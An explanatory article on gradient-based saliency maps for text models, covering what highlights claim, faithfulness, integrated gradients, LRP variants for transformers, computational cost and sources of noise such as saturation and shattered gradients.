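# Gradient-based saliency maps for text models: why they are noisy and what the randomisation tests show

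## What does a saliency map of a text claim to show?

A saliency map scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it mattered to the output. The parts are pixels in an image and words or pieces of words in a text, where software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights. A gradient-based saliency map takes its scores from the model's gradient, which lists how fast the output changes when each input number changes very slightly. Researchers also use the terms "highlight explanation", "input salience" and "feature attribution" with much the same meaning.

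People want such maps because a deep network runs a long computation that is hard to follow, on input features that mean little individually, as Bau (2024) explains in *Salience Maps*. A saliency map reduces that computation to a direct link between input and output, without changing the trained model. Gradients are one way to get the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists others: deleting or masking tokens, fitting a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour near one input, dividing credit by a rule from game theory, and reading the model's internal attention weights. Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models that write text one token at a time.

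### From a film review to a highlight

*Salience Maps for Text* is a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, Google's software for inspecting models. In the tutorial, a small sentiment classifier labels the review "a sometimes tedious film" as negative.

A program first splits the review into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a text model takes as input. These four words might make four tokens, while a rare word would break into several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. Early text classifiers used vectors of ten or sixty numbers, and the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, uses 768.

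From this point on, the model works only with numbers. Layers of arithmetic combine the embeddings into a logit, the model's raw score for a class. The sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), turns the logit f into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 for "negative" (an invented figure) would give about 0.88.

A saliency map works backwards from the logit or the probability to one score per token. Some methods give scores that are never negative, which the Google tool shows in purple, with darker shades for higher scores. Others give signed scores, shown on a scale from red to green. According to the tutorial, removing a token with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the class, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. The sign only makes sense relative to one class, since a word that counts towards "negative"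 counts against "positive".

Swapping one word in this review gives some independent evidence of what a map ought to show. When the tutorial's writers replaced "tedious" with "exciting", the classifier switched to "positive" with very high confidence. The signed scores shifted substantially, but the unsigned gradient scores hardly moved. This may be because both words matter a great deal, and an unsigned score cannot show that they push the prediction in opposite directions.

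### Where the gradient is exactly right

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gradient with a linear model of two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), the model's weights. If w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, raising x₁ by 0.01 raises f by 0.03, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers f by 0.01. These rates hold at every input and for steps of any size, so a map that shows 3 and −1 describes the model completely.

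The map can still mislead a reader who wants to know how much each variable contributes to the output. If the input is x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 5, the output is 0.3 − 5 = −4.7, and nearly all of it comes from x₂, the variable with the smaller weight. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of attribution, both of which are correct. A local attribution describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, here 3 and −1. A global attribution describes each feature's effect compared with some baseline, here 0.3 and −5 if the baseline is zero.

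There is no such guarantee for a deep network, because its output is a curved function of its inputs and the gradient at one input is the slope at that point alone. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example of a one-variable function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the variable scores zero on the map, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

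### From pixels to words

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought gradient-based saliency maps to image classification in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, where the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. They acknowledged that this reasoning does not apply directly to a deep network, whose class score is "a highly non-linear function" of the image. They therefore approximated the score near the given image with a linear function, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient at that image, and used the weights as the map. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010 for a different family of classifiers.

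The gradient was attractive because it is fast to compute. The obvious alternative is to cover part of the image, and Bau describes how Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the fall in the class score at each position. That takes hundreds of runs of the network for one picture, while the gradient takes a single backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues interpreted their maps as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object. They used the maps to help draw boxes round objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method, unlike theirs, had learned from object locations. The maps therefore carried useful information about where objects were, but locating an object is different from showing why the network chose its label.

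A word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a small amount, so it is less clear what a gradient measures for text. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) represented each word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the dictionary. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient at that embedding. They trained a network on film reviews, scored whole sentences in the same way, and kept only the top-scoring ones. They then tested the selection with a second, much simpler classifier. It labelled 83.04% of reviews correctly when given the full text, 82.84% when given at most a fifth of the sentences, chosen by saliency, and 73.20% when given the same share chosen at random.

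These striking numbers come from a simple classifier that could find the sentiment in the chosen sentences. They show that the sentences contained the sentiment, but not whether the original network had relied on the same sentences.

*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), one of the first papers to use gradient maps on text, stayed closer to the image method and plotted the absolute size of the gradient for every number in every embedding. For "I hate the movie", "hate" got high scores in all three of the paper's recurrent networks (models that process a sentence word by word). For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the map for the simplest network showed high scores only in the second clause, yet the network labelled the sentence very negative. Given the second clause alone, the same network confidently labelled it positive.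 The negative label must therefore have come from the first clause, which the map had left almost blank. Li and colleagues called this a limitation of the method and suspected that first derivatives are too rough an approximation for a highly non-linear model.

### What a reader may take the highlight to mean

Someone who sees "tedious" highlighted may conclude that a small change to the word would change the output, that removing the word would change it, or that the model used the word to produce the output. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

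In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) use "sensitivity" for how much the prediction changes when the input changes slightly, and "saliency" for the marginal effect of each input word on the prediction. The plain gradient measures sensitivity. This is an odd thing to measure for text, because slightly changing the embedding of a word such as "tedious" doesn't produce the embedding of another word.

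Removal methods measure a token's importance by, for example, setting its embedding to zero, running the model again and subtracting the new output from the old. A text of n tokens needs n + 1 runs. Removal can also mean leaving the word out or replacing it with a mask token, which are different operations, so someone has to choose between them. They also produce strange inputs, such as "A sometimes film", and a model trained on few such strings may change its output because the input is odd. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, consider it hard to separate that effect from the loss of an important word. Redundancy is another problem. In a review such as "a tedious, boring film", deleting either adjective might change the output little because the other expresses the same judgement, so both would look unimportant.

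Most readers want to know what the model "used", but this is the least well defined thing a saliency map claims to show. Wang and colleagues point out that importance has no rigorous mathematical definition, and that infinitely many lists of scores would fit a single prediction. Scores for single tokens also cannot express how words work together. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence, where the name "Rodney" in the claim matters because it matches "Rodney" in the evidence. Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods over attention weights, but grant that a bag of token scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

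### Faithful, or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

A map can be faithful to the model but implausible to a reader, or plausible but unfaithful. In the blog post *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) mention film-review classifiers for which the phrase "7 out of 10" is enough to trigger a positive verdict, even after someone rewrites the rest of the review to be hostile. A faithful map of such a classifier would highlight the rating and not the adjectives, and many readers would think the map was broken. If the map highlighted the adjectives instead, it would look sensible but hide the classifier's fault. Jacovi and Goldberg give a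 more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation.

They therefore argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, since people who could tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with the maps does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. This problem motivates checks that need no human judge, such as the randomisation tests, which replace what a model has learned with noise and check whether its maps change.

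Another such check, the deletion test, removes or masks the highest-scoring tokens, reruns the model and measures how far the model's confidence falls. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, treats a large fall as evidence of faithfulness and a rise in confidence as worse than no change.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so must leave something out. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the sensible standard for saliency maps too, and some maps can still do badly by it.

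### The case of "eastwood"

How much can hang on the choice of method? Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the research paper behind the blog post, show four maps of one sentence from a standard set of film reviews, all for the same BERT classifier. The gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient at each token, gives "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an "empty" input to the real one, puts it in the middle. Gradient times input, the dot product that Denil and colleagues had used, gives it the lowest score. So does LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's answers on copies of the text with random tokens masked. (In Filippova and Ebert's version of the picture, LIME's score is middling.)

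A developer who suspects that the classifier associates particular names with good or bad reviews would want to know about "eastwood". Bastings and colleagues remark that this developer could not tell whether the example supports the suspicion or counts against it.

Part of the disagreement is harmless. The gradient norm and gradient times input use the same gradient, but the norm measures sensitivity, like the weights of the linear model, while the dot product estimates a contribution, like the weighted inputs. If the gradient is large and points away from the token's embedding, the norm will be large and the dot product strongly negative. The same token can then rank first on one map and last on the other without an error in either.

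Bastings and Filippova class both integrated gradients and gradient times input as measures of a word's marginal effect. If the two methods' maps disagree, either at least one method approximates that effect badly, or the methods rest on different definitions of the word's absence. The maps alone don't show which explanation is right.

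## How do the main methods turn gradients into one score per word?

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on assumptions. Each one defines importance through choices, such as which input to compare the real one with or how to distribute credit inside the network. The formulas show these choices. In them, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, f is the model output that the map explains, and gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ, a vector with one rate of change for every number in the embedding.

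### Choosing the output to explain

A gradient is taken of a single number, so computing a saliency map requires choosing one. For a classifier, this is usually the logit or probability of the predicted class.

With two classes, it matters little whether the plain gradient is taken of the probability p or the logit f. Since p = σ(f), the chain rule gives ∇p = p(1 − p)∇f. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.105 at a logit of 2 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6, but it is the same for every token in the text. The probability's map is therefore the logit's map scaled down, with the tokens in the same order. Bastings and colleagues tried both and found that the choice changed the results only for integrated gradients, which combines gradients from many inputs, each with its own value of p(1 − p).

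A model with many classes computes probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their total. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A map of a single logit can therefore highlight a token that raised every logit equally and had no effect on which class the model predicted. The gradient of the probability also depends on the other classes' logits, but it becomes tiny when one class has nearly all the probability.

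A difference of logits avoids both problems. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied how language models choose between singular and plural verbs by explaining the logit of the form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form. After "The keys on the table", this would be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Words that make any verb likely raise both logits, so their effects cancel out, which leaves the words that favour the plural. The difference also has a direct meaning, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If it is 2, "are" is about 7.4 times as probable as "is". However, the map explains only the choice between the two words compared, so comparing "are" with "were" instead would give a map about tense.

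### From hundreds of numbers to one

In the base version of BERT, the four tokens of "a sometimes tedious film" yield 4 × 768 = 3,072 gradient values, which must be reduced to four scores to highlight the phrase. This problem is much smaller for images, because a grey pixel has one gradient value and a colour pixel has three. Wang and colleagues note that Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three.

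For text, researchers have used several ways to reduce a token's gradient to one score, and these can disagree completely. For example, suppose a token has a two-number embedding, (1, 1), and its gradient is (3, −3).

| Reduction | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | add the absolute values of the gradient's components | 6 |
| L2 norm | square the components, add them, take the square root | 4.24 |
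| Mean | average the components | 0 |
| Dot product | multiply each component by the matching number in the embedding, then add | 0 |

By either norm this token matters, and by the other two measures it doesn't matter at all.

The norms measure how much a small change to the embedding could change the output. Moving the embedding a distance of 0.01 in the steepest direction changes the output by 0.0424, which is 0.01 times the L2 norm. If each of the embedding's two numbers can move separately by up to 0.01, the output can change by up to 0.06, which is 0.01 times the L1 norm.

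Arras and colleagues use the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm because both give scores that can be added. If a tokeniser splits "tedious" into two pieces, the word's score is the sum of the pieces' scores. With the ordinary L2 norm, two pieces with scores of 3 and 4 make a word with a score of 5, not 7.

The mean is harder to justify. It is proportional to the change in output when every number in the embedding rises by the same small amount, and there is no particular reason to measure change in that direction. Suppose we flip the sign of the second number in every embedding and adjust the next layer to compensate. The model still gives the same output for every text, but the gradient in the example becomes (3, 3) and its mean changes from 0 to 3. The two norms and the dot product stay the same. Some published studies have used the mean, but it did badly when Bastings and colleagues tested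 it on BERT.

The dot product is the score that gradient times input gives:

score of token i = gᵢ · xᵢ

If the gradient stayed constant as the embedding xᵢ shrank to zero, the output would fall by exactly gᵢ · xᵢ. The score therefore estimates how much the output would fall without the token. In the example, the score is 0 because shrinking the embedding from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) lowers the output by 0.3 through the first number and raises it by 0.3 through the second. The output is still sensitive to changes in the embedding in other directions.

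### Integrated gradients

The slope of a deep network rarely stays constant over such a distance, and at the real input it may be almost flat, a condition called saturation. Integrated gradients deals with this by measuring the slope at many points on the way. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "no information", and it follows the straight line from the baseline to the real input x:

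score of token i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢ f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here ∇ᵢ is the gradient at token i's position, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient along the line between them, and the score is the dot product of that average with the difference between the token's real and baseline embeddings.

The one-variable function from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose it climbs from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

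This is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from baseline to input. The proof in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the rate at which the output changes is the sum of every input's slope times the distance that input travels. Adding up those rates over the whole path gives the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving meaning to the scores' size and sign. Completeness also gives the scores a unit, which gradient norms lack, so a score of 0.2 represents 0.2 units of the change in output.

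Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, each requiring one backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps are needed for an error within 5%, and that its translation model took 100 to 1,000. If the sum of the scores doesn't match the change in output, as completeness requires, the user should take more steps. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) measured the difference between the two for a BERT film-review classifier as 0.304 with 50 steps and 0.055 with 250.

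Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight path gives each variable 0.5. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because the output doesn't change until x₂ does. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. The argument for the straight path is that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles.

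Other methods average over several paths from the baseline to the input. One, from game theory, averages over every order of adding the inputs. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, while the game-theory rule splits it equally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

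### What stands for an absent word

For images, the usual baseline is an all-black image, which is a valid input but shows nothing. Text has no obvious equivalent, so researchers have tried several baselines.

The zero vector is the simplest baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents the least possible importance. The paper concedes that a text of zero vectors is not a valid input. The padding token, which fills short texts out to a common length, is part of the vocabulary, but Enguehard objects that its embedding is untrained and may happen to lie close to a meaningful word. The unknown token stands for words missing from the vocabulary. The mask token is the best justified choice for BERT, which was trained to guess random words that the token had replaced.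 Enguehard argues that the mask token should ideally be about equally close to every word, and in his tests integrated gradients performed much better with it than with padding. GPT-2 and some other models have no mask token.

The choice of baseline changes what the scores explain. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative. If it gives 0.40 to a row of mask tokens, the scores must add up to 0.55. If it gives 0.90 to a row of padding tokens, they must add up to 0.05, so any large positive scores must be offset by negative ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* therefore recommends a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. A near-zero output isn't enough, however, because someone can alter a picture imperceptibly so that the network's score for a class drops to zero, and a map computed from that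 baseline would partly reflect the alteration.

Any token that is the same in the baseline and the input also scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. For a translation model, the paper's baseline kept the start and end markers of the sentence, so these scored zero even if the model relied on them.

### The points between words

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so its embeddings are 30,000 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space. The point halfway along the straight line from "good" to the padding token generally doesn't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that because a model is trained on real embeddings, its gradients at in-between points may reveal little about how it treats text.

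The discretised version of integrated gradients keeps the path closer to real words. The algorithm starts at the word and picks one of its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary as an anchor. It then adjusts any of the anchor's coordinates that don't lie between those of the word and the baseline, takes the result as the next point, and repeats the search from the anchor. The word's score is the sum of each point's gradient times the step to the next point, so completeness still holds, apart from the error of using finite steps.

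Sanyal and Ren measured the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real word. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on short film reviews, the distance fell from 0.344 on the straight line to 0.229 or 0.227, depending on how the anchors were chosen. The points are still not real words, because their coordinates are adjusted. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) proposed another bent path with the same aim.

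Enguehard doubts that distance from real words is the main problem. When he used the mask token as the baseline, the ordinary straight path did better than the discretised one. He is more concerned that integrated gradients moves every word at once, which may produce a mixture whose meaning is far from that of the original sentence. His sequential version moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed.

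In sequential integrated gradients, the scores of the components of a word's embedding sum to f(x) − f(x with word i masked), but the scores of all the words no longer sum to any overall change. Apart from the error of the finite sum, a word's total before the final rescaling is therefore the effect of masking that word, which can be computed without gradients by running the model twice. This makes it a removal method, and like other removal methods it handles redundant words poorly. It is also slow. Enguehard's computer took about five days to score 2,000 long reviews with BERT. The method came out ahead in most of his tests, but those tests also worked by masking words.

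### Averaging over noise and dropping negative signals

SmoothGrad averages over a neighbourhood of the real input, not over a path. It adds random noise to the input, computes a map, repeats this N times and averages the maps:

E_smooth(x) = (1/N) Σₖ E(x + εₖ)

Here E is any map-making method, and each εₖ is a fresh draw of noise from a normal distribution with variance σ². Adebayo and colleagues say SmoothGrad is meant to reduce noise and visual diffusion in the maps. For text, the noise is added to the embeddings, so the noisy copies again match no real words. The user must choose N and σ, and Arras and colleagues point out that there is no criterion for tuning such settings without a known right answer.

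The formula doesn't specify whether to average the gradients before or after reducing them to one number. Suppose two noisy copies give a token the gradients (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Averaging the vectors first gives (0, 0), which has a norm of 0, because the opposite directions cancel out. Taking the norms first gives an average of 4.24, because the norm measures each gradient's size regardless of its direction.

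Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through if its input was positive and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative gradients. If a ReLU had a positive input and receives a gradient of −2 from the layer above, the ordinary rule sends −2 to the layer below, while the guided rule sends 0.

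The result is not the gradient of the model's output, so the argument about small changes doesn't apply to it. Wang and colleagues note that the method also cannot identify features that count against the prediction. It comes from image work, where it failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Many language models use smoother functions in place of ReLUs, so the rule has to be changed before it can be used on them.

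### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, starts from the output's value rather than its gradient. It assigns the whole logit to the output as "relevance" and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. The relevance in each layer should add up to the same total, a principle called conservation.

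A linear layer computes each output zⱼ as a sum of contributions aᵢwᵢⱼ, where aᵢ is an input and wᵢⱼ a weight. The standard rule, called epsilon-LRP, divides an output's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε)) Rⱼ

The small number ε, which takes the sign of zⱼ, prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has relevance 4, the inputs receive relevance 6 and −2. Relevance passes unchanged through a function with one input and one output, such as a ReLU. A token's score is the sum of its components' scores, so LRP doesn't require choosing a norm.

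Despite its different starting point, this method gives the same scores as gradient times input in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its sums), as Adebayo and colleagues report from earlier work. The scores differ when a network contains other operations.

Transformers, which include BERT and today's large language models, contain two such operations. An attention layer mixes information between tokens by forming weighted sums yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, and it computes the weights pᵢⱼ from the tokens themselves with a softmax. A normalisation layer subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its spread. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) rewrote gradient times input as LRP rules to check conservation layer by layer, and found that it fails in both types of layer.

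The break at the normalisation layer is drastic. Ali and colleagues prove that the total relevance below the layer equals the total above it multiplied by

1 − Var / (Var + ε)

where Var is the variance of the layer's input and ε is now a small constant inside the layer. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, about a millionth of the total survives. The reason is that doubling the input hardly changes the output of such a layer, so the slope in the direction of the input is almost zero. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

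Bastings and colleagues found that gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline performed identically on BERT, probably because BERT normalises its embeddings before the first attention layer. Shrinking the embeddings towards zero, as integrated gradients does here, therefore changes little in the rest of the network until the very end of the path, and the gradients along the way nearly all point in the same direction.

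Ali and colleagues repair both breaks by treating the attention weights and the spread as constants during the backward pass. Each layer is then linear, so the standard LRP rule applies. In code, this takes a few calls to a function that stops the gradient at chosen points, followed by ordinary gradient times input, with no extra computation. However, the map ignores how the model arrived at its attention weights. If a word such as "who" affects the output only by directing attention to a name, the map credits only the name.

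Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance flow through the attention weights as well. When the network multiplies two quantities, such as an attention weight and a token's value, each receives half the relevance of the product. For the softmax, with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, they derive the rule

Rᵢ(input) = xᵢ (Rᵢ(output) − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ(output))

which is what gradient times input would give for that layer. It doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this on the ground that a softmax with N inputs produces 1/N even when all of them are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. At normalisation layers they pass relevance through unchanged, and they show that treating the spread as a constant, which Ali and colleagues had proposed as a practical fix, follows from a more general theory.

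AttnLRP also needs only one backward pass. Arras and colleagues proved that it is also equivalent to gradient times input on a suitably modified network, and their implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies the same kind of rules to models that take both images and text.

Conservation gives LRP scores a unit, as completeness does for integrated gradients, but it does not always hold. Arras and colleagues note that the tokens' scores add up exactly to the logit only if the network has no bias terms, since these absorb some of the relevance. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions for transformers also lost relevance because they overlooked the positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text.

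A deeper objection to LRP is that two networks can give the same output for every input but receive different scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes two small networks for which this happens. Gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, so they would be the same for both networks. The difference in LRP scores is a fault if the map is meant to show how the output depends on the words, but it may be reasonable if the map is meant to show how a particular network reached its output.

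## Why are gradient maps cheap but noisy?

A BERT classifier represents a 500-token text as 500 × 768 embedding values. One way to estimate the slope of the output with respect to each value is to change the values slightly, one at a time, and rerun the model. This takes 384,001 runs, including the one on the original text. Backpropagation computes the same slopes with one forward pass and one backward pass. It applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting at the output, and all the tokens share the computation done at each layer.

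The backward pass takes about as long as the forward pass. When Ali and colleagues timed a transformer on short film-review sentences, a prediction took 0.024 seconds on average and a gradient-times-input map took 0.017. However, the backward pass needs extra memory, because the computer must keep or recompute the intermediate results of the forward pass.

### The cost for a 500-token text

Other methods need many more passes. The table counts them for one map of a 500-token text.

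| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies | 30 | 30 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated gradients with 500 steps | 500 | 500 |
| Removing tokens one at a time | 501 | 0 |
| LIME with 1,000 altered texts | 1,000 | 0 |
| LIME with its default of 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

If a forward pass and a backward pass take the same amount of compute, removing tokens takes about 250 times as much as the plain gradient, and LIME at its default setting takes 2,500 times as much. The multiple for removal depends on text length. A 30-token sentence needs only 31 runs, fewer than integrated gradients with 50 steps.

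How many steps integrated gradients needs depends on the model and on the purpose of the map. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), the approximation error levelled off at around 500 steps for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen needed about 1,000. A ranking of the words can stabilise in far fewer steps than the exact scores. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used integrated gradients to find words that an attacker had changed in news texts, and the ranking stopped improving after about 25 steps. Comparing an input with many baselines multiplies the number of gradients needed. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines, with 512 points on the path for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradients.

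LIME also takes longer on longer texts, because each model run is slower and more runs may be needed. *LIPEx* (2023) measured 15 seconds per explanation for texts averaging 44 words and 113 seconds for texts averaging 441 words, both with 5,000 altered copies. For pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens, *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) found that 5,000 copies gave different explanations each time LIME was applied to the same report. Stable explanations took about 50,000 copies and several minutes. Methods that need a lot of computation can therefore be noisy too, though in this case more computation reduces the noise. The plain gradient is the same each time it is computed, so its faults have other causes.

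People who call gradient maps noisy usually mean that unimportant words get high scores, or that the scores change after a trivial edit to the text or after retraining the model. Several mechanisms can cause these problems.

### Saturation

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, but integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives x the full score of 1.

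A map that was blank everywhere would at least warn the reader. The trouble starts when some words saturate and others don't. Take an invented classifier with three inputs:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.1x₃

Let x₁ and x₂ stand for "tedious" and "boring" and x₃ for some minor word, all with the value 1. The output is 1.1. Either adjective alone saturates the first part of the formula, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.1). If software scales the colours to the highest score, the minor word gets the darkest shade and the adjectives get none. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the three words scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to the output.

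*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives this effect as the reason some gradient maps of photographs highlight irrelevant features. Good training can make the effect worse. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that when a model fits its data almost perfectly, some inputs that matter to the prediction may have a gradient of zero.

### Shattered gradients

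Even where the gradient isn't zero, it may change abruptly from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained ReLU networks with a single input number and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

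The explanation comes from counting paths through the network. A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every unit along it is switched on. In the typical case that Balduzzi and colleagues analyse, an input switches on half the units in each layer, and two inputs have a quarter of the units switched on in common. Only half of the units that are active for one input are therefore active for the other. The share of common paths halves with every layer, and the correlation between the two gradients after L layers is

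1/2ᴸ

After ten layers this is about 0.001. Two inputs that activate exactly the same units have the same gradient, so the result doesn't apply to inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduce the shattering because part of the signal bypasses each layer. When the network also normalises its activations across a batch of examples, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding the input, and 0.1 without this scaling. Without residual connections, the correlation at that depth is indistinguishable from zero.

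It is unclear how much of this applies to text models. Transformers have residual connections, but they normalise differently from the networks analysed here, and many use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. The analysis also covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Some evidence from images suggests that sharp corners in the function contribute to the noise. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) replaced the ReLUs in an image classifier with a rounded version and found that its gradients fluctuated less. Shattering is a plausible source of noise in maps of text, but these studies don't show that it is a major one.

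### A small step and a whole word

Gradients could still mislead if the model were perfectly smooth, because they describe infinitesimal changes and edits to a text are always larger. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2. By the gradient, lowering x by 0.01 should lower the output by 0.02, and the actual fall is 0.0199. Lowering x to 0 should lower the output by 2, but the actual fall is 1.

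The size of this error differs from word to word, which can upset the ranking. Consider

f = x₁² + (2x₂ − x₂²)

with both inputs at 1. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1, so by removal they matter equally. Gradient times input gives the first a score of 2 and the second a score of 0. The scores even add up to the output, so a check on their sum would not reveal the error.

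*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gradient usefully approximates the effect of removal only if the model is nearly linear over the whole change the user cares about. Ordinary training does not encourage this linearity, and someone who receives a finished model may be unable to tell whether it is present. Words cannot change by small amounts, so *MASE* (2025) perturbs their embeddings instead.

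Transformers are far from linear partly because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, such as an attention weight and a token's value vector. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that gradient times input double-counts such products. If the scores for each factor add up to that factor's value (with bias terms included), the scores for the product add up to twice its value. The simplest case is x², which at x = 1 has a score of 2 but an output of 1.

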